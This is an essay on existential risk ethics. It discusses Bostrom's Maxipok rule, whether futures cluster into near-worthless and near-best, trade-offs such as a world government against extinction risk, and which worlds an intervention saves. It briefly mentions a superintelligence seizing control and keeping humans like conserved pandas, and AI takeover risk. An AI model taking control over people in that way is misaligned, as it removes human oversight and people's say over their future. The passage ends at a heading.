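# How the Way Humanity Avoids Extinction Shapes the Future That Follows

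## The question and the ideas it needs

Existential risk research is the study of how humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and how people can prevent this. In much of this work, survival is the goal. But how good the surviving world is may depend on how humanity survived. Humanity could survive the same danger through a world government, a surveillance system, a treaty, an underground shelter or luck, and each might lead to a different civilization.

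In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a "doomsday virus" that a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic might one day build, which would spread unnoticed for a long time and then kill most of the people it infected. Suppose two worlds face such a virus and both escape. In the first, a single government rules the planet and monitors every laboratory and home closely enough to stop anyone who tries to assemble the pathogen. In the second, governments stay separate, open their laboratories to each other's inspectors under a treaty, and make vaccines fast enough to stop an outbreak. A year later, the same number of people are alive in both worlds. Whether it was equally good to save both populations depends on details not given here, above all whether the monitoring ever stops.

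### Extinction, catastrophe and expected value

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) defines extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, rather than the end of the human species. Some end is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so only a premature one can be a catastrophe. The definition covers more than *Homo sapiens* because our species might evolve into, or give way to, other beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for feeling, which need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Where those beings live makes no moral difference.

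Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. It includes extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Bostrom's original definition covers outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime with no end would be an existential catastrophe, even if the population never fell. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) likewise counts an unrecoverable dystopia among the ways to destroy humanity's long-term potential, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Ord describes such a dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

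Such a dystopia can arise without a tyrant. In what Bostrom calls "shrieks", a technologically enhanced successor to humanity arises but realizes only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In what he calls "whimpers", an advanced civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds a catastrophe that the human species survives, in which an artificial superintelligence takes control, builds a nearly worthless future and keeps some humans alive, much as people now conserve giant pandas.

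The inhabitants might not know that a catastrophe has occurred. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance forms and hopes to win within a generation, but the regime has AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner core knows this. On Greaves's preferred reading, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, and a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it. Citizens of the first plague world could be similarly unaware, sincerely believing that the monitoring is an emergency measure.

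Nobody can be certain in advance how long a regime will last, so comparisons between futures have to use expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Conditional value is the expected value of the future given that something has happened, such as survival by a particular route. As an invented example, suppose that extinction is worth 0 and that the treaty world's future has an expected value of 80. Suppose the monitored world is equally likely to relax its controls, which would make its future worth 80 as well, or to keep them forever, which would make it worth 20. The conditional value of survival by monitoring is then 50, compared with 80 for survival by treaty.

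They also show that the word "catastrophe" is vague. Compared with a future worth 80, permanent monitoring loses three quarters of the value. Greaves defines existential catastrophe as the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value and accepts that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, so either 50% or 90% would do. Permanent monitoring is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

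### The Maxipok rule

That boundary matters a great deal for Maxipok, a rule Bostrom proposed for anyone pursuing the impartial good. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The reasoning is that if civilization could last for millions of years and spread to other stars, then almost everything of value lies ahead, and losing it all would be far worse than any ordinary harm. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

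Maxipok does little to distinguish the two plague worlds. If permanent monitoring falls short of an existential catastrophe, both worlds are OK outcomes, and the rule favours whichever policy makes survival more likely, even if the difference is tiny. How humanity survives matters under this rule only if it leads to something bad enough to be an existential catastrophe itself.

MacAskill and Assadi trace the appeal of this coarse test to an assumption they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two tight clusters, one near zero in value and one very good, with little in between, and that no one can move a future out of the clusters. If that is right, differences among surviving worlds are too small to worry about. They examine three arguments for Dichotomy.

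Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would drift over time toward the best track. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or take steps never to learn it. The argument from bounded value holds that goodness has a low ceiling, so almost any decent future comes close to it. But badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell ten times as large seems far worse than the original, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are. The last argument is that the very best use of resources may be so much better than the rest that any future which misses it is worth next to nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If only some of them use their share in the best way, the total value could be anywhere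 between nothing and the maximum.

These replies count against the strict form of Dichotomy, but a weaker form may be harder to refute. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, objects that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, to be judged by how often it gives good advice. The same commenter finds it plausible that most permanent changes that would pull civilization away from its best outcomes would also destroy more than nine tenths of its value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter presents this as an intuition, and it gives no reason to be indifferent between ways of avoiding extinction. If permanent changes for the worse are usually disastrous, a follower of Maxipok has to know whether universal monitoring is likely to become permanent, and what would follow if it did.

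Indifference could also rest on the belief that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and values change, so the means of survival might make no difference after ten thousand years. MacAskill and Assadi reject this because they think it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become practically unchangeable this century (called "lock-in") as that humanity will go extinct. Ord, whose central concern is existential risk, also grants in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that improving humanity's values before lock-in could guide humanity better for millions of years.

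### What the value consists of

In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) measure the value of a future by how much better or worse the universe is for having had intelligent life from Earth in it. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and a future that makes the universe worse has negative value. They treat the expected value of the future as roughly the probability of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, multiplied by the expected value of the future given survival. With their illustrative figures of 80% for the probability and 10% for the value given survival, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one. The question for this report is whether the value given survival depends on how humanity survives.

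The universe might still be settled after human extinction, even though extinction is assigned a value of zero. MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, other animals would more likely than not eventually produce a civilization. They also think there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle this region of space if no intelligent life from Earth did. If another civilization would have made good use of the same stars, human survival adds less value than it seems to.

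The definition leaves open what makes a universe better or worse, and moral views differ on that:

- Total utilitarianism adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it counts a happy person who comes into existence as a gain.
- Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more, perhaps vastly more, than creating happiness.
- Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, which makes it hard to say what is lost when future people never exist.

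Moral views can disagree about the two plague worlds in ways that are not obvious. A total utilitarian does not object to monitoring as such. If the single government kept a large population contented for a billion years, their lack of freedom would matter only insofar as it lowered their welfare. Someone with a suffering-focused view might even prefer the monitored world if it stagnated and stayed on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that settling space would multiply the number of sentient beings and so increase the total amount of suffering, even if the balance of good to bad improved. Person-affecting views face a different difficulty, because the two worlds will soon contain different people as different couples meet and have children. Someone born under the monitoring regime centuries later could not have lived in the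 treaty world, so it is unclear for whom the regime is worse, provided that lives under it are worth living.

People who doubt that extinction would be very bad still have reason to compare the ways humanity might avoid it. They can be unsure whether humanity's survival is good but quite sure that some ways of surviving are worse than others. Greaves expects many of them to regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

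### The routes and the two ways they could matter

A route to survival is the means or circumstance by which a world avoids extinction. The main candidates are these:

- Luck saves a world when a disaster that could easily have happened does not, as in October 1962, when, Ord recounts, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo and the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, refused consent.
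- Surveillance saves it when the authorities watch people and laboratories closely enough to stop an attack before it begins.
- World government saves it when a single authority can make rules for the whole planet and enforce them.
- Voluntary coordination saves it when separate states and companies agree to limits and keep to them, often with the help of defensive technology such as vaccines and protective equipment.
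- Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its designers or humanity would want, saves it by managing the dangers, possibly while giving whoever controls it a commanding lead over everyone else.
- Shelters save it when a small group outlives the catastrophe in a bunker or on a remote island and then rebuilds.
- Space settlement saves it when communities beyond Earth carry on after a disaster here.

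Real worlds would mix these. The first plague world relies on surveillance and world government together, the second on coordination and vaccines.

The route by which humanity survives can affect the value of the surviving world by changing it. A monitoring system that catches someone making a plague could also give the government a file on every opponent, and the government could keep the system and the files after the danger has passed. A route can also change the world for the better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to reduce extinction risk often promote global coordination, peace and stability, which make later catastrophes and changes for the worse less likely. For example, a treaty that began by regulating laboratories might leave behind inspectors whom all sides trust and governments that are used to settling disputes by negotiation.

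The other possibility is a selection effect, in which a route saves some kinds of world more often than others. A stockpile of vaccines makes a difference only in worlds where somebody releases the plague and nothing else stops it. MacAskill and Trammell suspect that worlds that need such a rescue are probably "a shambles in other ways, too". If so, the average world the stockpile saves could have a worse future than the average world overall, even if the stockpile does no harm to the worlds it saves.

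The two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose we could compare many possible histories and found that worlds that survived through surveillance were, on the whole, nastier than worlds that survived by treaty. Surveillance may have made them nasty, or they may already have been nasty, with rulers who trusted nobody, had no hope of a treaty, and chose surveillance because it was the only thing they could agree to. If surveillance does the damage, a world with a workable treaty on offer should take the treaty. But if the nastiness came first, dismantling the surveillance would not produce a treaty, and the next plague might kill everyone.

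## Weighing a lower risk of extinction against a worse future

A protective measure that makes society worse may still be worth having if it removes enough risk. To judge whether it does, we need to measure the safety and the damage in the same units. MacAskill and Assadi give a formula for this in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

The formula compares an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and P_b is the probability if they do not. K_x and K_b are the conditional values of the future in the two cases, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. The action's overall impact is

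(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term, the action's existential impact, is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value a surviving future would have had without the action. The second, its trajectory impact, is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

The formula gives existential catastrophe a value of zero. That is reasonable for extinction, but a permanent tyranny could be worse than nothing, and neither term counts the harm of making such a tyranny more likely. K_x could also be lower than K_b even if the action harms nobody, because the worlds it rescues may be worse than typical. The calculations below ignore this selection effect and assume that the rescued worlds are typical.

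MacAskill and Assadi describe a case called Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government reduces cultural and moral diversity and permanently increases authoritarian control, which makes civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

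With K_b set to 1, K_x is 0.95. P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1. The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the overall impact is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. A follower of Maxipok would form the government anyway, because a 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the risk were 10%, the same government would raise the expected value of the future from 0.90 to 0.95. In general, removing a one-off risk r while permanently losing a fraction d of the future's value changes the expected value from 1 − r to 1 − d, so the trade is worth making only if d is at most r. Removing a 1% risk justifies a permanent loss of at most 1%. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, so a government that removed all of it could justify a permanent loss of up to about 17%.

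Maxipok gives the wrong answer in the original case only because the 5% loss there is moderate and certain. Suppose instead that the government had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing, but would otherwise do no harm. The expected value would still be 0.95, but a follower of Maxipok would now reject the government, because the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe would fall from 99% to 95%.

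### If the danger returns every century

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well humanity is doing over time. Extinction ends the curve, and the world government lowers it by 5% throughout. In Strong World Government, the danger of extinction lasts only one century. This makes the government look worse than it might be, since terrorists would presumably still know how to make bioweapons in the next century.

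In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out Ord's simple model of recurring risk. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The probability of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of all future centuries adds up to v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries. If the world government halves the risk in every century but lowers each century's value to 95% of what it was, the expected future is 199 centuries, worth about 189 at the original value. This nearly doubles the value of the future, even though the government gives less protection this century than in the original case.

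Halving a one-off risk of 1% would justify a permanent loss of only about 0.5%, while halving the same risk in every century would justify a loss of about 50%. The difference is even larger if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. In a version of Thorstad's model where a century's value rises in proportion to its number, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first, the future is worth 9,900 times as much as the present century without the government and 37,810 times as much with it.

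The loss could also be temporary. The table gives the expected value of the future in centuries at today's value. The figures for a danger that lasts one century are based on humanity having exactly 100 centuries if it survives.

| Danger | Loss under the government | Without the government | With the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% this century only, which the government removes | 5% for ever | 99 | 95 |
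| 1% this century only, which the government removes | 5% this century only | 99 | 99.95 |
| 1% every century, which the government halves | 5% for ever | 99 | 189 |
| 1% every century, which the government halves | 5% this century only | 99 | 198.95 |

The government makes the future worse only if the loss outlasts the danger. This is a good argument for the reauthorization clauses that MacAskill and Assadi propose for major international laws and treaties. If the government's powers expired unless people renewed them in a genuine vote, the loss might be temporary rather than permanent.

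The figure of 189 centuries depends on the government halving the risk for ever. If it halved the risk for only this century and the damage stayed, the future would be worth about 94.5 centuries, less than the original 99. The protection would have to last about eleven centuries to make up for a permanent 5% loss. Thorstad thinks institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their descendants would still be doing it millions of years from now. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies to the damage too. The claim that the government's authoritarianism will last for ever but its policing will not needs a reason. One possible reason is that cultures that die out do not come back, while new weapons might defeat old methods of inspection.

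The value of reducing one danger also depends on how large the others are. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes estimates of the value of preventing biological catastrophes for leaving out other extinction risks. Suppose that bioterrorism still carries a 1% risk per century and the government still halves it, but that other dangers add 19% per century. The total, 20%, is the figure Thorstad uses for a pessimistic view. Without the government, the expected future is 4 centuries. With it, the expected future is 4.13 centuries, which at 95% value are worth 3.92, so the government is again a mistake. Making the future permanently worse to reduce one danger is not worthwhile if the others will probably kill everyone soon anyway.

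The time of perils hypothesis is that total risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. If it is true, the one-off rule is roughly right again, and removing a 20% risk this century would justify a permanent loss of about 20% of the future's value. Whether risk will fall is disputed.

### Whether moderate losses are possible

A defender of Maxipok can object that the Strong World Government scenario could not happen. If Dichotomy is true, a government could only change the probability of ending up among the near-best futures or the near-worthless ones, not make the future 5% worse for ever. MacAskill and Assadi show that, if differences within each group are also small, an action that is close to the best overall must be close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe too.

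The idea comes from an e-mail Bostrom wrote in reply to Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). Beckstead had argued that smaller changes of direction might matter as much as preventing catastrophes, citing the drafting of the US Constitution as a choice that later generations find hard to undo. Bostrom answered that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and offered convergence as a reason to expect this.

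If good civilizations converge on the best course, an authoritarian world government might eventually repair its own damage. MacAskill and Assadi compare this convergence to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough. But in their counterexample, an immortal dictator would have no competitors, so cultural evolution could not force an improvement, and the dictator's preferences would determine society's course.

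A more subtle argument for convergence is based on wealth. People's selfish wants are mostly limited, while there is always more good to do, so future people might be rich enough to spend nearly everything on doing good even if they care about it only slightly. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. People may also spend their wealth on mistaken moral aims, as a religious believer might by filling the galaxy with temples.

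Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against the view, held by a surprising number of people who read drafts of it, that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences may want very different worlds. People also haven't thought about morality for long, so their views may be similar now but diverge with further reflection.

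A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that people who want to do whatever is right, and not just advance a particular cause, have a reason to pool their evidence and may come to agree. This seems to me a better reason to expect convergence. It could hold for a society of conscientious people, but it gives no reason to expect a dictator to agree with them.

According to Forethought, MacAskill now estimates that a surviving future will achieve 5–10% of the possible value on average, up from less than 1% a few years earlier. An average in that range doesn't settle whether Dichotomy is true, because it could mean that nearly all surviving futures are mediocre, or that one in ten or twenty is superb and the rest are worthless.

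#### Bounded value

The second argument for Dichotomy is that value has a low upper bound. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Intuitively, they would not trade this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, no matter how good that future was.

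The world government could still be worth choosing if value has an upper limit. Suppose value rises with total wellbeing along a curve that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1. If total wellbeing is already at 3, reducing it by 5% lowers value from about 0.995 to 0.993, a loss of less than 0.2%. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would outweigh that loss.

But the example works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it and high enough that the present world does not. If the present world were already close, a long future would add little. The example also assumes that humanity's wellbeing makes up most of the wellbeing in the universe. If there are a great many other civilizations, humans can change the total only slightly, and the curve relating wellbeing to value is almost straight over so small a range. A 5% loss of humanity's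 wellbeing would then remove about 5% of the value that humanity adds.

A further problem is that badness has no similar limit. Humanity might be able to reach about 10^22 star systems. If one happy planet is near the ceiling, a future that used all those systems to produce suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would make human survival bad in expectation, which would not support Maxipok.

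#### A few goods far better than the rest

The third argument does not depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If valorium is thousands of times better than the other likely uses of those resources, the most important effect of a world government is any change in the chance that someone produces valorium. The 5% loss would be trivial in comparison.

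The evidence for such large differences is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and pleasure may behave the same way. All of this is weak evidence about what minds unlike ours could experience.

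Even if valorium exists, dividing space among groups would allow futures of intermediate value. Star systems are so far apart that they may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division could last. A slightly larger share for the groups that produce valorium would then make the future slightly better. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out, so the total would be hard to influence and the most important thing would be to survive until the division. This is a good objection if power is widely spread by then, but a world government might leave one group in charge of everything.

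MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be unsure about all these questions, and that averaging a two-cluster distribution with more spread-out ones puts some probability in the middle. They acknowledge that the case where Dichotomy is true could still dominate the average, even if it is unlikely, if the best futures would be vastly better in that case. But the same argument would let even more extreme and less likely theories dominate, which they see as a reason to distrust the argument.

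### What remains of the case for Maxipok

I think the replies refute the strict form of Dichotomy, but Maxipok doesn't need the strict form, because it is a rule of thumb and can have exceptions. Bostrom had already granted in an e-mail to Beckstead that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome in the same way.

The best reason for keeping it is that we know much more about the permanence of extinction than about the permanence of anything else. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) points out that extinction has an obvious mechanism for making its effects last, whereas most other attempts to improve the far future depend on speculation about very long causal chains. This can change the verdict on the world government. If its 5% loss has only a 10% chance of lasting and otherwise soon fades, the expected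 loss is about 0.5%, so removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth it. The government is a mistake only if the loss has more than a 20% chance of lasting.

Taken to its limit, though, this argument supports a different rule. If nothing short of extinction has lasting effects, we should maximize the probability that some civilization originating on Earth survives, and not worry about permanent dystopias. MacAskill and Assadi note that someone following this rule would have no reason to work on aligning AI, since an AI that killed everyone could carry on a civilization of its own. Few defenders of Maxipok would accept this, because they think a bad regime or a hostile AI could last. If so, it is hard to see why a moderately bad regime could not last too.

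Maxipok also has a political advantage. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant similarly said that preventing extinction will attract a broader coalition than other ways of changing the long-term future. MacAskill agreed with the framing. The participant added that work on values will therefore be more neglected, which is a reason for some people to do it.

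Cotton-Barratt argues in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that a case where Maxipok fails is not enough reason to discard it without practical guidelines for finding something better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest instead working on any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is harder to apply than Maxipok because it requires estimating effects that nobody knows how to measure well.

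Maxipok is probably good enough for choosing between a vaccine programme and an asteroid survey, since neither is likely to permanently change how people are governed. It is a poor guide to whether the world should have a single government, because the founders of such a government would also be choosing permanent political control.

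## Which worlds an intervention saves

The calculations so far assumed that rescued worlds are typical, but *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) argues that they often are not.

The argument rests on the selection effect. Some worlds are more prone to a given catastrophe than others, for reasons their inhabitants do not fully know, so an effort to prevent it is more likely to save those worlds. Some of those reasons also affect how good the future would be if the world survived. The future of a world saved by the effort may therefore have a different expected value from the future in general, and the size of the difference depends on the catastrophe.

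Trammell's example of such a reason is human psychology. Under the peaceful hypothesis, which Trammell associates with the psychologist Steven Pinker, violence keeps declining until it disappears. Under the violent hypothesis, some anger and impulsiveness will remain no matter how good conditions become, and will keep producing fights, mass torture and world wars. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so asteroid defence saves average worlds. Nuclear war is more likely in a violent world, so an organization that works to prevent it, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, saves violent worlds more often.

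In the extreme version of the argument, violent worlds have futures worse than extinction, so a war that causes extinction prevents something worse. The argument also applies if violent worlds have good futures, but less good than those of peaceful worlds. In that case, preventing nuclear war is still worthwhile, but removing one percentage point of risk from asteroids does more good than removing one point from war.

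A commenter asked whether Trammell meant a civilization that barely survives a disaster and then falls into chaos. Trammell answered that this would be an extreme case and that the point holds even if no bombs fall. If your effort is what prevented nuclear annihilation, you probably live in a world that was more prone to it than you had thought.

### The general formula

Let d be the amount by which an intervention cuts the probability of extinction in a given kind of world, and let V be the value of that world's future if it survives. Suppose that extinction is worth zero and that the intervention leaves V unchanged. The gain in that kind of world is d multiplied by V. The expected gain, averaged over all the kinds of world that ours might be, is

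E[dV] = E[d]E[V] + Cov(d, V)

The first term is the average cut in risk multiplied by the average value of a future, which is how most people would estimate the gain. The second term, the covariance, is positive if the intervention cuts risk most in the worlds with the best futures and negative if it cuts risk most in the worlds with the worst. In Trammell's example of asteroid defence, the covariance is zero. Dividing the expression by E[d] gives the average value of a saved world, which is E[V] + Cov(d, V)/E[d].

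Another commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* pointed out that dangers also differ in what they leave behind. A pandemic that killed every human might leave other species to build a civilization, while a hostile AI might conquer other parts of the universe. V therefore has to be the value of survival minus the value of whatever would have replaced us.

### Well-run and badly run worlds

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the effect with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, a surviving future achieves 19% of the value of the best feasible one, and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, a surviving future achieves 1%, and the risk is 38%. Averaged across the two states, the value of a surviving future is 10% and the risk is 20%.

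Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds, 500 of each kind. Without intervention, catastrophe destroys 10 of the well-run worlds and 190 of the badly run ones. If an intervention averted a catastrophe in our world, ours must be one of those 200, and the probability that it is badly run is 190/200, or 95%. The expected value of its future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Each point of risk removed is therefore worth about a fifth of the value calculated from the 10% average.

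The worlds that survive without help are better than average. Of these, 490 are well run and 310 are badly run, and their futures are worth about 12% on average. Anyone who used these worlds to estimate the value of a rescue would overestimate it more than sixfold.

If an intervention removed all the risk, the expected value of the future would rise from 9.62% to 10%, a gain of 0.38 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk by the average value would give a gain of 2 points. The difference, −1.62 points, is the covariance between risk and value.

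This calculation assumes the intervention prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world, but other interventions might not. The three interventions in this table each cut the average risk by one percentage point.

| How the intervention cuts risk | Cut in well-run worlds | Cut in badly run worlds | Average value of a saved world | Gain in the expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
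| In proportion to the danger | 0.1 points | 1.9 points | 1.9% | 0.019 points |
| Equally everywhere | 1 point | 1 point | 10% | 0.10 points |
| Only in well-run worlds | 2 points | None | 19% | 0.19 points |

The last intervention does ten times as much good as the first, although both reduce extinction risk by the same amount. It might be, for example, an inspection treaty that works only if governments are trustworthy enough to keep it. Trammell made a similar point about efforts to make people care about more kinds of beings. Such efforts would reduce extinction risk only by first making people better, so the worlds they saved would tend to be good.

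This advantage is limited because well-run worlds have only two points of risk to remove, so the third intervention can do no more. The first intervention could become twenty times larger. Even then, half of its total gain of 0.38 points would come from well-run worlds, though they make up only one in twenty of the worlds it saved.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives similar practical advice. It treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then flourishing, so raising the chance of survival is worth more where flourishing is more likely. "Optimistic" interventions, which improve the chance of survival most where the future would probably be good, may therefore be the better choice even if they reduce the overall risk by less.

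#### Worlds that are almost beyond saving

The same essay has a model of effort that changes the result. In it, a small effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor in every world. If p is the probability of survival, the increase in p is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and small when p is near 0 or 1.

With MacAskill and Trammell's figures, this makes little difference, raising the value of a saved world from 1.9% to about 2.4%. But if the risk in badly run worlds is 99%, the effort raises the chance of survival about twice as much in well-run worlds as in badly run ones, and a saved world is worth about 13%, more than the 10% average. An intervention may therefore save few very dangerous worlds, even though most catastrophes happen in them.

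#### Dangers that come later

In their footnotes, MacAskill and Trammell add that a world where somebody has just prevented one catastrophe probably faces a high risk of others. Suppose the two states last, and each world faces the same risk again in each of the next ten centuries. A saved world then has only about a 5% chance of surviving all ten, compared with 41% for a world picked at random from the original thousand and brought safely through this century. If nearly all the value lies beyond those ten centuries, saving a world is worth only about a tenth as much as the average suggests.

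JackM, a commenter on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. Preventing one catastrophe is not enough for long-term survival, which requires permanently low risk. A civilization that achieved this would probably be well coordinated, so its future might be better than average. This holds in the model, where a saved world that survives ten more centuries is 84% likely to be well run and has an expected value of about 16%. JackM also noted an exception, a world that made itself safe through authoritarian mass surveillance.

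### When the dangerous worlds are the better ones

The covariance can also be positive. MacAskill and Trammell give an example based on how much capability AI developers could in principle get from a fixed amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, AI will reach dangerous levels of capability faster and a takeover is more likely. But each unit of computation could then also produce more value in the long run, so preventing a takeover would tend to save worlds with more valuable futures.

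Suppose, using invented figures, that high and low efficiency are equally likely. Under high efficiency the risk is 30% and a surviving future is worth 15%, and under low efficiency they are 10% and 5%. The average future is worth 10%, but a saved world is 75% likely to be a high-efficiency one, so it is worth 12.5% on average. MacAskill and Trammell still think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, because they are unsure how closely efficiency is tied to either the risk or the value. They acknowledge that this judgment is debatable.

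Larks, another commenter on MacAskill's post, thinks competition is a bigger counterexample. Competition between companies, scientists and countries has produced much of human progress, but it also drives the risk from AI. A world under a single ruler might be safer but worse to live in. If so, the worlds that need saving are the competitive ones, which are worth more than average.

MacAskill agreed with much of the history but doubted it would apply to a world with advanced AI. Free societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, an advantage that will end once every society has made all the discoveries there are to make. They also let people with different aims live together, which may matter less if people can design their successors. MacAskill was torn about whether centralized or decentralized worlds would do better, and described the claim about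 badly run worlds as "a bit of a throwaway argument" that could be very important if true.

Larks's example shows that "well run" combines two things, since a world can avoid disasters even if little good happens in it. MacAskill and Trammell assume in their figures that the two go together. That seems more plausible when recklessness or corruption makes the world dangerous than when rivalry does, so the sign of the covariance may depend on the source of the danger.

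### How much an averted catastrophe reveals

Some dangers may be unrelated to how good the future would be. In the same discussion, Ben West observed that much of the risk from AI depends on how hard AI is to align and how quickly it can improve its own software. Neither seems to have much to do with whether a surviving civilization would flourish.

MacAskill replied that the relevant worlds are those where humanity survives only because somebody acted. Alignment was not impossibly hard in these worlds, since the action worked, but nobody else had done what was needed. MacAskill thinks such a world is probably "pretty messed up", because people in a sensible world would have taken the precaution anyway.

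This reply also applies to asteroids. A well-run world would probably have its own telescopes and deflection plans, so an extra asteroid programme matters more often in a negligent world. Trammell's contrast between asteroids and war is therefore too sharp. But people can also overlook a precaution because the problem is new or because few people have the necessary skills, and then its absence is only weak evidence that the world is badly run.

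A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* objected that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which do not show that people are violent. Trammell replied that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would still disproportionately save violent worlds as long as some of its work aimed to prevent deliberate attacks, but he granted that there might not be much difference between its work and asteroid deflection.

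Causes of danger shared by well-run and badly run worlds weaken the selection effect without removing it. Suppose the risk is 12% in well-run worlds and 28% in badly run ones, which keeps the average at 20%. A saved world then has a 70% chance of being badly run, and its expected value is 6.4%. The drop from 10% to 1.9% in the original example depends on badly run worlds being nineteen times as dangerous as well-run ones.

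#### Whether bad worlds can improve

Another commenter accepted that an averted war might reveal something about how people behave now, but not much about how they will behave in the distant future. The person who would have started the war might have acted differently in other circumstances, or might be unlike most people. Even widespread violent tendencies could change, since the science of human behaviour is young and people may one day alter their own biology. The commenter compared Trammell's reasoning to letting a child keep a gun because an accident would only show that the child had always been reckless.

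If this objection is right, some badly run worlds in the two-state example would become well run after a rescue. Suppose half of them would, making their futures worth 19%. A saved world would then be worth about 10.5% and the average world 14.5%. The selection effect would still lower the value of a rescue, but by about a quarter instead of four fifths. How much reform weakens the effect depends on whether there is time for it. If a violent society soon made its institutions permanent, better psychology a century later would come too late to change them.

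Trammell conceded that the objection counted against the nuclear example, but said the general point could rest on beliefs about technology or many other things. The commenter answered that most of these also depend on human psychology, and so could change. The potential efficiency of algorithms does not depend on psychology and nobody can change it, but in that example the selection effect makes rescues more valuable.

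Another commenter objected more broadly that the long-run value of the future was mostly predictable from general considerations, such as that agents tend to seek what makes them happy. If so, V is nearly the same in every surviving world and the covariance is close to zero. Trammell found it plausible that a full analysis would support this conclusion, but thought that people should do the analysis before relying on it.

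### Reasoning from the cases where one's help matters

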